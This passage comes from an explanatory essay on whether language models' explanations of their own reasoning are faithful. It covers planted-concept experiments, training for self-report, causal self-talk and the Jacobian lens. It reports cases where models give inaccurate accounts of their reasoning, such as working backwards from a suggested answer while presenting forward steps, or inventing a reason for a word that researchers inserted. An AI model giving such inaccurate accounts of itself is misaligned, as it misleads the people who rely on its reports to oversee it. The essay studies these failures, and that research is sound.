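Barez and colleagues class this as an incomplete chain of thought and describe such texts as "lossy, not false". This understates the problem, because the model described a different procedure instead of shortening its own. It also wrote the explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used the written 15 to reach 95.

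Text a model writes before its answer can mislead too. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, a trigonometry problem came with a suggested answer of 4. The model's working included a cosine of 0.8, which led to 4, but according to the graph, the model had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer.

### Reporting planted states

When researchers test a model's report about an ordinary answer, they first have to find out what happened inside the model, which is difficult. They can avoid this by planting a state themselves and asking the model about it. In one such experiment, published in October 2025, Lindsey took the difference between a model's activations on text in capital letters and its activations on the same text in ordinary letters, which gave him a direction for capitals. He added this direction to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and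 asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

The model reported noticing something before it had written anything about shouting, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text. When Lindsey planted nothing, the model almost never reported noticing anything. But it detected and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength. It didn't detect states that were too weak, and states that were too strong made its replies confused. The planted states were also artificial, and a model that can sometimes name one may still be unable to explain why it answered "Juana".

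Another of Lindsey's experiments came closer to asking a model for its reasons. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. If he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state and not only on the text, as a genuine report should. But any reason it gave was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

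### Training models to describe themselves

If untrained reports are unreliable, training may improve them, but correct descriptions to train on are hard to find. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) solved this by giving models preferences the researchers knew in advance. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between things like flats or holidays according to randomly chosen weights, so that a flat's natural light might count twice as much as its quiet surroundings. The training examples contained only choices, but the models could then report the weights fairly accurately. Further training on correct reports made their reports more accurate, including for decisions this training had not covered.

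This is better evidence than a plausible explanation of an ordinary choice, because nobody could guess random weights from what people usually like. It still doesn't show how the model produces its report. The model might draw on the states that determine its choices, or it might simulate a few choices and infer the weights from them. Either way, the report would correctly describe how the model tends to choose, but not the steps by which it chose.

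Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about their own internal computations, such as what a certain feature responds to or how patching the model's activations would change its output. The training used tens of thousands of examples, with correct answers taken from interpretability methods. The trained models did better than chance on new questions, and usually explained themselves better than a different model could explain them, even a more capable one. But their explanations can only be as good as the methods that supplied the answers. If an automatic method labels a feature "giver" when it responds to any name before "gave", the model will learn to repeat the mistake.

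A different approach is to make the model use its own report. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz tried this in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), with an agent that searched a simulated building for ducks. Each of four rooms contained a duck with a different tag, such as "dax". The agent had to remember where each duck was, and it also reported its beliefs about their locations. Roy and colleagues call a report correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour is consistent with it, and causally faithful if the behaviour also changes to match when someone alters the report. If we change "the dax is in the red room" to "the dax is in the blue room", an agent looking for the dax should go to the blue room.

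An ordinary probe can't pass the second test, because nothing in the agent depends on its output. Feeding the report back into the agent didn't help either, since the agent already had the same information in memory and could ignore the report. Roy and colleagues therefore sometimes reset the memory to an earlier state during training, so that the agent had to rely on its latest report for what had happened since. This taught the agent to act on what it reported.

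The method makes an agent's reports accurate partly by changing its behaviour to match them. This suits a builder who wants an agent with trustworthy explanations, but it is less useful for finding out why an existing model gave a particular answer.

### States that a model can put into words

A model may be able to report some of its internal states and not others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for the ones it can report, using a new tool called the Jacobian lens. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how an activation affects the model's later words, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

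Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of states the J-space. The model can use these states for many purposes. For example, once a state for France is active, the model can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still write fluent, grammatical text and recall simple facts, but it lost its more demanding abilities.

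The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available for speech, planning and other uses. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who have helped to develop this theory, discuss in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) how far the comparison goes. We can use the lens on Claude's explanations without settling whether Claude is conscious.

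The lens can help us check a reason that a model gives. Suppose a chat model says it answered "Juana" because Kristi was the giver. If the lens finds the concept of a giver just before the answer, the model had at least represented something like its stated reason in time to use it. We would still have to intervene on that state to test whether it affected the answer, because the concept may only have been ready for use in a later sentence. The lens also averages over contexts, so it could miss a state that leads to the word "giver" only in unusual sentences.

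If the lens shows nothing about giving, the model may have chosen "Juana" through the same routine processing that handles grammar, which mostly happens outside the J-space. The model might then have no access to what produced the name, and its remark about givers would be a guess about its own behaviour, much like an outside observer's.
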